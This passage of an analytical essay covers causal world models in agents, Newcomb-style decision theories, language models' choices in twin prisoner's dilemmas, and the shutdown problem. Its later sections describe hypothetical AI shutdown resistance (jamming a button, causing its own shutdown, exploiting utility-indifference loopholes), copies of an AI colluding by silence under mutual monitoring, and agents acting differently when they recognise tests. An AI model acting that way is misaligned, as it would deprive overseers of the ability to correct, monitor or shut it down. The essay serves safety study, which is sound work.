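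The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. It fails by at most a fraction δ relative to the best possible agent. So if δ is 0.5, it achieves each goal at least half as often as the best agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

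For a transition that happens half the time, with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101 and at most about 0.03 when n = 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does this well on long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions, where an error small in absolute terms can be many times the true probability.

We again look for the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two goals for 100 separate pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. It switches when r is about 30, so we can infer from its choices that the door opens about 30% of the time.

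Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. A robot whose only goal is to have the door open after its next action must learn that pushing is more likely to work than knocking, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The dispatcher also makes only one decision at a time, but we could recover the probabilities from its choices because we kept changing the plant.

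Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which an agent's average shortfall was no more than 4%. So the result seems to depend on agents being good at long goals on average, which is a much more realistic condition than never failing badly.

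Pursuing many goals still requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many interventions. Suppose the valve and the alarm affect each other within a single time step, so that an agent only sees them change together. The transition probabilities would be compatible with a causal arrow in either direction. An agent could use these probabilities to plan for any goal, but it wouldn't know what to expect if somebody wedged the valve shut.

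### Learning from somebody else's experiments

An agent's training data can contain experiments that the agent didn't perform. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, because in its data the other car moves whenever the light turns green. If the drivers sometimes acted at random, the model might be able to separate the effects of their actions from their reasons for acting.

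Ghosh has each expert follow its usual policy with probability 1 − σ and act at random with probability σ, then trains models on the resulting records. In three coordination tasks with two to four agents, the models' errors fell as σ rose. Under adversarial policies, which the models had not seen in training, the errors fell by a factor of up to about 100.

Ghosh also compared 1,240 trained models and found that the more accurate ones had better causal graphs, but only because a high σ improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models with the same σ, graph quality was unrelated to accuracy, and a model with no graph did as well as one that used a graph to limit which variables could affect which. The graph did help when the agents could see only part of the environment and when the layout was new, but an incorrect graph was worse than none. This fits the theorems, which require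 an agent to have the information in a causal model but not to store it as a graph.

Random actions alone aren't enough, because the experts' other actions still reflect intentions that the records leave out. Ghosh's proof therefore assumes that these intentions affect what happens next only through the experts' actions.

An agent can also learn from records how to experiment. Records from hundreds of plants might show an engineer wedging the valve shut, listening for the alarm, and then deciding what to do. They don't show whether the valve affects the alarm or the alarm affects the valve in a new plant, but an agent that learned to imitate the engineer could run the same test there and find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) reports that agents trained only to imitate an expert could discover and use causal links that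 never appeared in their training data, as long as they could intervene when tested.

This doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what a set of records can establish but not what an agent can do after learning from them. It does affect what we can conclude from Richens and Everitt's first two theorems, which require good policies after each intervention but don't specify how the agent gets them. An agent that experiments after every change might start with no model of the plant and learn everything from the new data. To conclude that the agent already had a model, we have to assume that it adapts without further learning, as the doctor on the new ward does.

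### Does everyone find the same structure?

A realist can take these theorems as strong support. They apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design or training, so capable agents in the same environment should learn the same causal structure. If that structure were only a feature of an agent's viewpoint, it would be odd that agents with different viewpoints all had to learn it.

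A perspectivalist can reply that somebody has to choose the variables, interventions and goal that the theorems start from. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about the variables. It says that the recovered model shows which causal relationships an agent believes in, "given that I represent the world in terms of these variables".

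The choice of variables matters. In the resistor circuit, for example, an instruction to set the heat to 2 mW was ambiguous. The theorems require variables that people can change separately, but they don't determine which variables those are.

The choice of goal and interventions, by contrast, changes how much agents must learn about the plant without making them disagree about it. In the first plant, an agent whose score depends only on the valve doesn't need to know about the alarm, while the dispatcher needs to know about both. If people only interfered with the alarm, the dispatcher could ignore the valve. A wider range of goals or interventions would give these agents more of the same structure to learn.

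So the realist seems to be right about everything that happens after the variables are fixed. The plant, not anybody's viewpoint, determines whether a perfect dispatcher switches at 5/9 or 5/6 in the test with the valve wedged open. But the theorems can't show that one list of variables is the correct one, and they don't bear on Price's creatures. They define an intervention as leaving a variable's causes alone and changing its effects, so anyone who applies them has already decided which direction counts as forwards.

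The Alignment Forum post also objects that Richens and Everitt's agent is told of each intervention directly, whereas real agents have to work out what has changed. Richens and Everitt have a good answer to part of this. Adapting to unannounced changes is harder than adapting to announced ones, so it requires at least the same knowledge. But the added difficulty makes it less likely that any real agent adapts well enough for the theorem to apply. The dispatcher, for instance, can't see the valve or the alarm and would have no chance of adapting without being told what had changed.

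Even an agent with a correct causal model sometimes cannot work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a planner that starts with the causal model and a list of possible changes, and updates its beliefs about which change has happened. In the paper's example, a fair coin begins to land heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes give the same results for a fair coin, but if somebody swapped in a coin that always landed heads, the first change would leave it at 100% heads and the second would reduce it to 50%.

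### What a recovered model leaves out

Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers the probability of each variable given its direct causes. These probabilities answer every question at Pearl's second level, but not every question at the third. In the case of the pill, the two explanations give the same probabilities for every intervention. An agent could therefore adapt perfectly to every intervention without knowing whether the pill does nothing or helps half the patients and harms the rest. Its success in treating populations doesn't show that it can tell when it has harmed an individual patient, which matters if its designers want it to avoid such harm.

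The theorems also don't show that an agent uses the model we recover from it. The Alignment Forum post compares this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility function from an agent's choices but doesn't imply that the agent contains one. Richens and colleagues agree that they have proved only that the information is present in the policy. We would have to look inside the agent to find out how it uses that information.

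Still, the information could be useful to overseers. Definitions of harm and deception often rely on a causal model, and people may not have one for a complicated environment. If a capable agent must have learned one, overseers could try to extract it. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, suggests asking which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which might help limit power-seeking. Richens and colleagues point out that their method can also recover mistaken beliefs, if we assume the agent does well according to its own model rather than the facts.

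However, these methods require the observer to know the agent's goal. Suppose the dispatcher values a correct decision to send nobody one and a half times as much as a correct decision to send an engineer. In the test with the valve wedged shut, it would switch at 4/7 instead of 5/7. An observer who thought it valued the two equally would conclude that it expected an alarm 12.5% of the time, when it actually expected one 30% of the time. The observer could discover the mistake by turning the alarm on and off with known probabilities, because the dispatcher's choices would then depend only on its values. For a more complicated goal, nobody may know which tests of this kind to run. An agent that recognised the tests might also behave differently in them than it otherwise would.

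A correct causal model isn't specific to any one goal either. Richens and Everitt's third theorem implies that the same model that lets one planner keep the alarm silent would let another keep it sounding. An agent's skill at adapting is therefore not evidence that it has learned what its designers want, even when that skill proves that it understands the plant.

The theorem also doesn't cover human overrides, because Richens and Everitt consider interventions on the environment but exclude those that change the agent's decision. The dispatcher could adapt perfectly to any change to the valve and the alarm without having learned anything about what happens when a manager cancels its order to send an engineer. If designers want an agent to have accurate expectations about being overridden, they have to include overrides in its training.

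Richens and Everitt also assume that an agent's decision is an intervention, and their definition of the best policy depends on this assumption. An agent's success under this definition can't show that the definition is right, because anyone who doubts the definition would also doubt that the agent had chosen the best policy.

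## Newcomb's problem, copied agents and rival counterfactuals

The usual reason for doubting that a decision is an intervention is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to take only that box. Nothing you do now can change what is in it.

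### Three calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box, and equally reliable about people who take both. If you condition on your choice, you treat it as evidence about her prediction. If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million, so you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the chance is 1%, and you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

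Intervening on the act leads to the opposite choice. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Setting your act from outside does not change p, so taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The third calculation intervenes one step further back, on the rule that produces your act. The predictor based her prediction on what sort of chooser you are, so changing the rule changes both the prediction and the act. A rule of taking one box is worth $990,000, and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000.

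Each calculation corresponds to a decision theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility after conditioning on it, which here is taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility after intervening on it, which is taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed the third theory, FDT, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. An FDT agent takes one box because the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function.

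Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, nobody imagines one showing 7336 for 6288 + 1048 while the other shows something else. Similarly, the FDT agent doesn't imagine choosing one thing while an accurate model of it chooses another. It isn't trying to use its later act to change the prediction, so it doesn't have to deliberate backwards in time as Price's creatures do.

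EDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's problem but can disagree elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without it get the cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and gives the smoker pleasure worth $1,000, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1 million. A simple EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two problems on the grounds that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent can notice its own craving, after which deciding to smoke gives it no further evidence about the lesion. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, that version of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

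### Where each theory intervenes

Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagrams leave the decision node without a mechanism. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds one. The lower layer of a mechanised graph contains ordinary variables, here the decision D, the prediction P and the payoff U. The upper layer contains a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind D is the agent's decision rule, R.

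In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from D and P to U, from R to D, and from R to the mechanism behind P, because the predictor's method responds to the agent's rule. The three theories carry out different operations on this one graph:

- EDT computes E[U | D = d]. Learning the decision gives information about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT computes E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts the arrow from R to D, so the decision carries no news about the prediction.
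- FDT computes E[U | do(R = r)]. The intervention reaches the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

This precision is useful because decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristic devices and leave their formal status unclear, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues.

The theories also differ over what to do with observations. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second one if she expects you to take only that box when you see it full. If you see the million, EDT now agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes, since your choice gives you no evidence about a box you can see into. But agents who reason this way usually find the second box empty, and MacDermott and colleagues calculate that they average $11,000. Agents who leave the $1,000 behind whenever they see the million average $990,010.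 The extra $10 comes from the 1% who find the second box empty and take the $1,000. To get the larger average, an agent has to choose a rule instead of an act, and evaluate that rule without taking account of what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call such an agent updateless. FDT is updateless, and EDT and CDT also have updateless versions.

### An exact copy

People rarely meet a reliable predictor of their choices, but an AI can meet an exact copy of itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

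This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. Defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects, its copy does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate. An FDT agent also cooperates, because the same function determines both choices.

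An updateless CDT agent intervenes on its rule, so whether it also cooperates depends on what counts as changing that rule. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. For most variables both are obvious, but here they aren't. Changing your rule could mean altering the compiled program on your own machine, which leaves the copy as it was. It could also mean changing how the shared source code compiles wherever anyone runs it, which changes the copy too. They call a model with the first kind of intervention physical and a model with the second kind logical. CDT uses the physical model and FDT uses the logical one.

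| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last two rows describe the same machines and code. They differ only in the final column, because each row uses a different definition of setting the variable.

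### An experiment for each theory

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could obtain the probabilities that each theory needs. For EDT, the agent could watch similar agents face the same choice. For CDT, somebody could assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, somebody could assign rules at random.

To see how these experiments relate, suppose half of a large group would naturally take one box and half would take both. In the smoking problem, suppose half of the group has the lesion and only they would naturally smoke. The average payoffs are then:

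| Experiment | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: both boxes | Lesion: refrain | Lesion: smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch people choose | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assign the act by surprise | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Assign the rule before the predictor studies anyone | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The third experiment distinguishes the predictor from the lesion, which the first two can't do. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two problems differ in an important way. They similarly argue that a CDT agent would gladly make a binding promise to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, but would see no point in promising not to smoke.

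Followers of every theory could consistently accept all the figures in the table and still disagree about what to do. An EDT agent can object that the second experiment measures what happens to people whose acts surprise the predictor, and that the agent's own act probably won't. A CDT agent can object that the first experiment compares people whose opaque boxes had different contents. Among people whose opaque box was full, those who took both boxes left with $1,001,000 and those who took only the opaque box left with $1,000,000. Fernandes, who wants to separate counterfactuals used for control from those used as evidence, could consistently accept both of the first two rows, but a planner still has to choose which quantity to maximise.

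The familiar taunt against CDT is "if you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards people only for the act she expects, not for how they decide, and that anybody can predictably take one box. The two sides don't disagree about any measurement, so it seems right that we could have data on every result without settling which one should guide the choice.

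This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, it applies only to an agent already in front of the boxes. An engineer who writes an AI's decision rule before the predictor studies the AI is in the same position as the person running the third experiment. The engineer's act causes the prediction, so even a causal decision theorist should write a rule that takes one box. CDT can therefore recommend that the engineer build an AI that doesn't follow CDT.

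Second, FDT doesn't fit the pattern, because nobody knows of an experiment that would supply its probabilities in general. When two copies share a source file, an engineer can edit the file, recompile both and see what they do, which comes close to the logical intervention. But two programs written separately can compute the same function without sharing a file, as two makes of calculator do. Editing one doesn't change the other, and nobody can make 6288 + 1048 equal a different number to see what both calculators would display.

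MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could find out what they need to know. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph of logical dependencies as an input, and say that learning such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until somebody solves it, the designer has to decide which systems count as running the agent's function. If the designer counts too many, the AI will expect strangers to cooperate whenever it cooperates.

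### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks the problem is more basic than missing data. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that if the function in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians make such suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. In such a proof, anything that follows from the supposition counts as true under it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

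He asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. That is an ordinary claim about the world that could have been true. MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think an updateless version of EDT, which conditions on the agent's rule, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It leads to the same choices as FDT in all three problems in the earlier table, and we can get its probabilities from observation.

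Schwarz also rejects some of FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something you did that would ruin you if it came out. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not an option. He admits that neither side can prove its case here from neutral premises.

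In his other case, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So FDT tells him to have children, and followers of FDT in this situation lead worse lives than followers of CDT.

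The case is a good objection to the claim that FDT agents always do better. Which agents do better depends on whether we compare only agents facing the same choice or also consider how their dispositions affect which choices they face. It also depends on their environment, since someone could set out to punish FDT agents.

Schwarz's most useful point for designers is that they can get cooperation without FDT. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each clone cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, the two serve 2 years in total if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the other confesses, they serve 10 in total whatever she does. So a CDT agent with these values can stay silent without any unusual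 counterfactuals.

An observer who saw only the clone's silence couldn't tell whether it had unusual values or unusual counterfactuals. Its choices in other situations would distinguish the two explanations. For example, Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But an overseer who infers an AI's goals from its choices has to assume something about the AI's counterfactuals, just as someone inferring the dispatcher's model of the alarm has to know what the dispatcher values.

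### Made up, but not arbitrary

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the difficulty of defining such suppositions that counterfactuals in general are human constructions. He argues that, given the exact state of the universe and of an agent, the agent can make only one decision, so the other options exist only in somebody's model. He therefore thinks we should ask which definitions are useful for which questions, rather than look for the one true definition.

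Leong adds that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. To justify one way of constructing them, we imagine using it in various circumstances and compare the results with what would have happened if we had used another. That comparison itself relies on counterfactuals, so the justification is circular. Leong doesn't think this makes it invalid, because he thinks all justification is circular in the end. He offered a $1,000 prize for the best response.

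In the winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, the user tailcalled accepts that counterfactuals are made up but holds that causation is real. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms, and those whose behaviour has good effects leave more descendants. Creatures that reason causally therefore become common, whether or not anybody compares them with alternatives. This replaces part of the justification with a description of what happened. But tailcalled concedes that the circularity may return when we explain why those creatures did better, and a commenter objected that judging one decision theory better than another already requires a decision theory.

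The post also sketches a proof that, if a designer selects an AI's code for its consequences, the best code acts as though it follows CDT. The proof assumes that computation is unlimited and that the code affects the world only through the computer's outputs. It fails if the code is also in a public repository, because others can read the code and respond to what it would do. This exception is large for AI systems, because other programs can inspect or run copies of them. We should expect the proof to fail in such cases given the third experiment, where the rule affects the payoff through the prediction as well as the act.

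Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a middle position. He compares counterfactuals with probabilities, which can be subjective but must still obey rules of coherence. He favours requiring counterfactuals to be consistent with what the agent predicts from the evidence. At the least, when the agent supposes the act it actually performed, the counterfactual outcome should match what actually happened.

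In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can meet that minimum and still always take both boxes. If it knows this about itself, it expects $11,000 from taking both, which is what it gets on average. It expects $10,000 from taking one box, because it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box is full. People who take one box average $990,000, but the agent never does, so its own experience never contradicts its forecast. Requiring its forecasts for untaken acts to match those people's results would rule out CDT, but a causal decision theorist would say that this requirement assumes EDT. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, conditioning on its taking one is undefined.

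Demski was more optimistic. MIRI (2021) quotes him as saying he had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics, and points readers to a critique by Alex Mennen. The wider problem remains unsolved. A later forum exchange, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, quotes Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, as writing in 2023 that his theory showed decision theory to be "more puzzling than ever".

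Leong's conclusion seems too strong for the first three experiments. People chose which experiments to define, but the results then didn't depend on anybody's way of thinking. The conclusion fits FDT's logical suppositions much better, since no procedure could produce a result that corrects them.

### What learning from reward produces

A designer might hope to avoid the dispute by letting an AI learn from the rewards it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a common kind of learner that estimates the average reward for each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others.

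In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy, which is the probability that it takes only the opaque box, but not what it will choose on a given occasion. She puts the 10 in the opaque box with that same probability.

| How often the learner takes one box | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Learner's overall average |
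|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner shifts towards taking both. Its overall average falls as it does so, even though it estimates each action's value correctly throughout.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, although always taking one box would earn twice as much.

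Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict your policy, goes where he expects you to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours whichever city currently looks better, apart from a little exploration, can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops exploring could also get stuck taking one box, because it would no longer find out that taking both pays more.

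Bell and colleagues think that milder versions of the problem are common. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving may well get better results. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn to cut in front of them, and the daily experiment will no longer predict how well careful driving works.

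The learner ends up with CDT's answer because its exploration is a version of the second experiment, in which somebody assigns acts by surprise. If the predictor could foresee every action, including the random ones, exploring would produce the figures from the first experiment, and the same learner would come to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that the version with such a predictor is an ordinary decision process that standard learning methods can handle. So a designer who chooses a learning method has not yet chosen a decision theory, because what the learner settles on also depends on what the predictor can foresee.

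In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility, and ranks policies by their worst expected result among the hypotheses it allows. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. The two are equal at α = 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, so it chose the policy with the higher average earnings in each case.

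Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how her prediction depended on the agent's policy, and they say it had nothing left to learn in this setting. They present the result as choosing the best action for the correct reason, but an ordinary planner with the same model and the same instruction to compare policies would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that the program can use such a model, but it doesn't show how an agent would acquire one.

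### What language models choose

Language models' training data includes much discussion of Newcomb's problem, so we can ask them which decision theory they endorse as well as observe how they play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers asked for each decision ten times.

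Without a mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less often as similarity rose, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

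The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. Some treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whom they couldn't influence, as CDT recommends. Others took the similarity score as the probability that the other player would match their choice, and then had to assume what it would do otherwise. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, a player who assumes that the opponent will otherwise defect should cooperate if the chance of a match exceeds 0.1%, while one who assumes that the opponent will otherwise do the opposite should cooperate only if it exceeds 50.05%. The score alone therefore doesn't determine the counterfactual, even for models that agree to treat their choice as evidence.

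The models also cooperated less selectively than this reasoning implies. Kundu and colleagues found that three of them sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on random noise. So the models' cooperation isn't good evidence that they follow EDT or FDT consistently.

Their stated opinions have moved further from CDT. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. In the experiments for *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

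Nobody knows why language models tend to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests three explanations: people who rate answers may find one-boxing more thoughtful and cooperative, it may correlate with being right about other things, or it may be correct. The third explanation would need evidence from outside the models, since their agreement could come from shared training text.

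Answers to these questions can also be misleading about which decision theory a model favors. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that the program will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think a warning is unnecessary.

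Training can change these opinions. The Kimi experiment used a game in which two players each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The experimenters took 16 attempts by Kimi K2.6 at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average.

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. Each cooperator averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 points, each defector averages 24/15 = 1.6, and the group averages 0.75. Training therefore keeps making defection more likely until every attempt defects and scores zero. Bell and colleagues describe the same trap, but with a predictor where this example has copies of the model. An attempt that happens to differ from the rest doesn't change what the others do, so training rewards it for differing.

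The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, it said yes 18 times out of 20, though it had never said yes before training. The experimenters stress that they chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and that ordinary training would probably have a weaker effect in the same direction.

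So a designer who trains a model against copies of itself may unintentionally change the model's counterfactuals. One participant in the forum exchange about FDT considered specifying the counterfactuals directly, but thought that telling Claude to follow FDT exactly would probably be dangerous while the theory has open problems. The participant preferred to describe what a good theory should achieve.

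The choice of decision theory matters for oversight because some safety proposals have AI systems police one another. MacDermott and colleagues point out that these proposals rely on each system doing best by exposing the others. But two copies that follow EDT or FDT might both keep quiet, even without communicating. Training them towards CDT would remove that reason for silence but also make them worse at cooperating where people want them to. Schwarz's approach also applies here, since a monitor that cares about exposing misconduct for its own sake has no reason to keep quiet in return for its copy's silence, whichever of the three theories it follows.

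## Shutdown buttons and counterfactuals written by the designer

Designers can also alter a planner's counterfactuals on purpose. The usual reason is to keep an AI from interfering with its own off switch, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study the crudest kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down, and they want an agent that meets five conditions:

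1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent a press.
3. It doesn't try to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Meeting all five at once is the shutdown problem, and a fixed reward for shutting down doesn't solve it. Suppose a factory robot expects 10 points from its normal work, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. The robot can jam the button, but loses 1 point by doing so. If shutting down on request earns 4 points, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and jamming it is worth 9. If shutting down earns 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 on average, and the robot can get 16 by pressing it itself. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while the robot still expects 10 points from its work. If a breakdown cut that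 to 3, the robot would gain 7 points by getting itself shut down instead of working.

Soares and colleagues also distrust penalties for jamming the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the difficulty to a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophic states earn points. It concludes that an agent maximising the discounted total of a single reward function can't meet all five conditions across that class. But designers can also change what the agent supposes when it plans.

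### Utility indifference and managing the news

Soares and colleagues examine a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutting down as the agent's prospects change. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function and U_S one that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent takes an action a, finds out whether somebody has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its overall utility is U_N if nobody has pressed the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody has, where

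f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first part of this compensation gives the agent what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. If the robot gets 4 points for a shutdown, f is 6 before the breakdown and −1 after it. The agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. After a press, it shuts down properly because its last action has no effect on f.

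There is a loophole, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with a coin. The agent gets 10 points of normal utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can simply watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. It values the two plans as follows:

Watch: E[U_N | not pressed] = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Build the arm: E[U_N | not pressed] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

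Once the arm is built, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. So when the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent is compensated as if it had lost a guaranteed 10 points. It would give up almost 5 points to build the arm. By the same reasoning, it might take wild gambles, or do something alarming after any bad luck so that people shut it down. Soares and colleagues compare this to the criticism that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help.

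It does help to evaluate each plan under an intervention that holds the button up. The coin then stays fair, because holding up the button doesn't affect it. Building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't build the arm if it costs anything.

The designer has to apply the intervention to the right thing, though. Replacing only the conditional expectations inside f with interventions halves the gain without removing it:

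| How the designer sets the agent's utility | Heads, no press | Tails, arm presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f conditions on no press | 10 | 10 | 10 |
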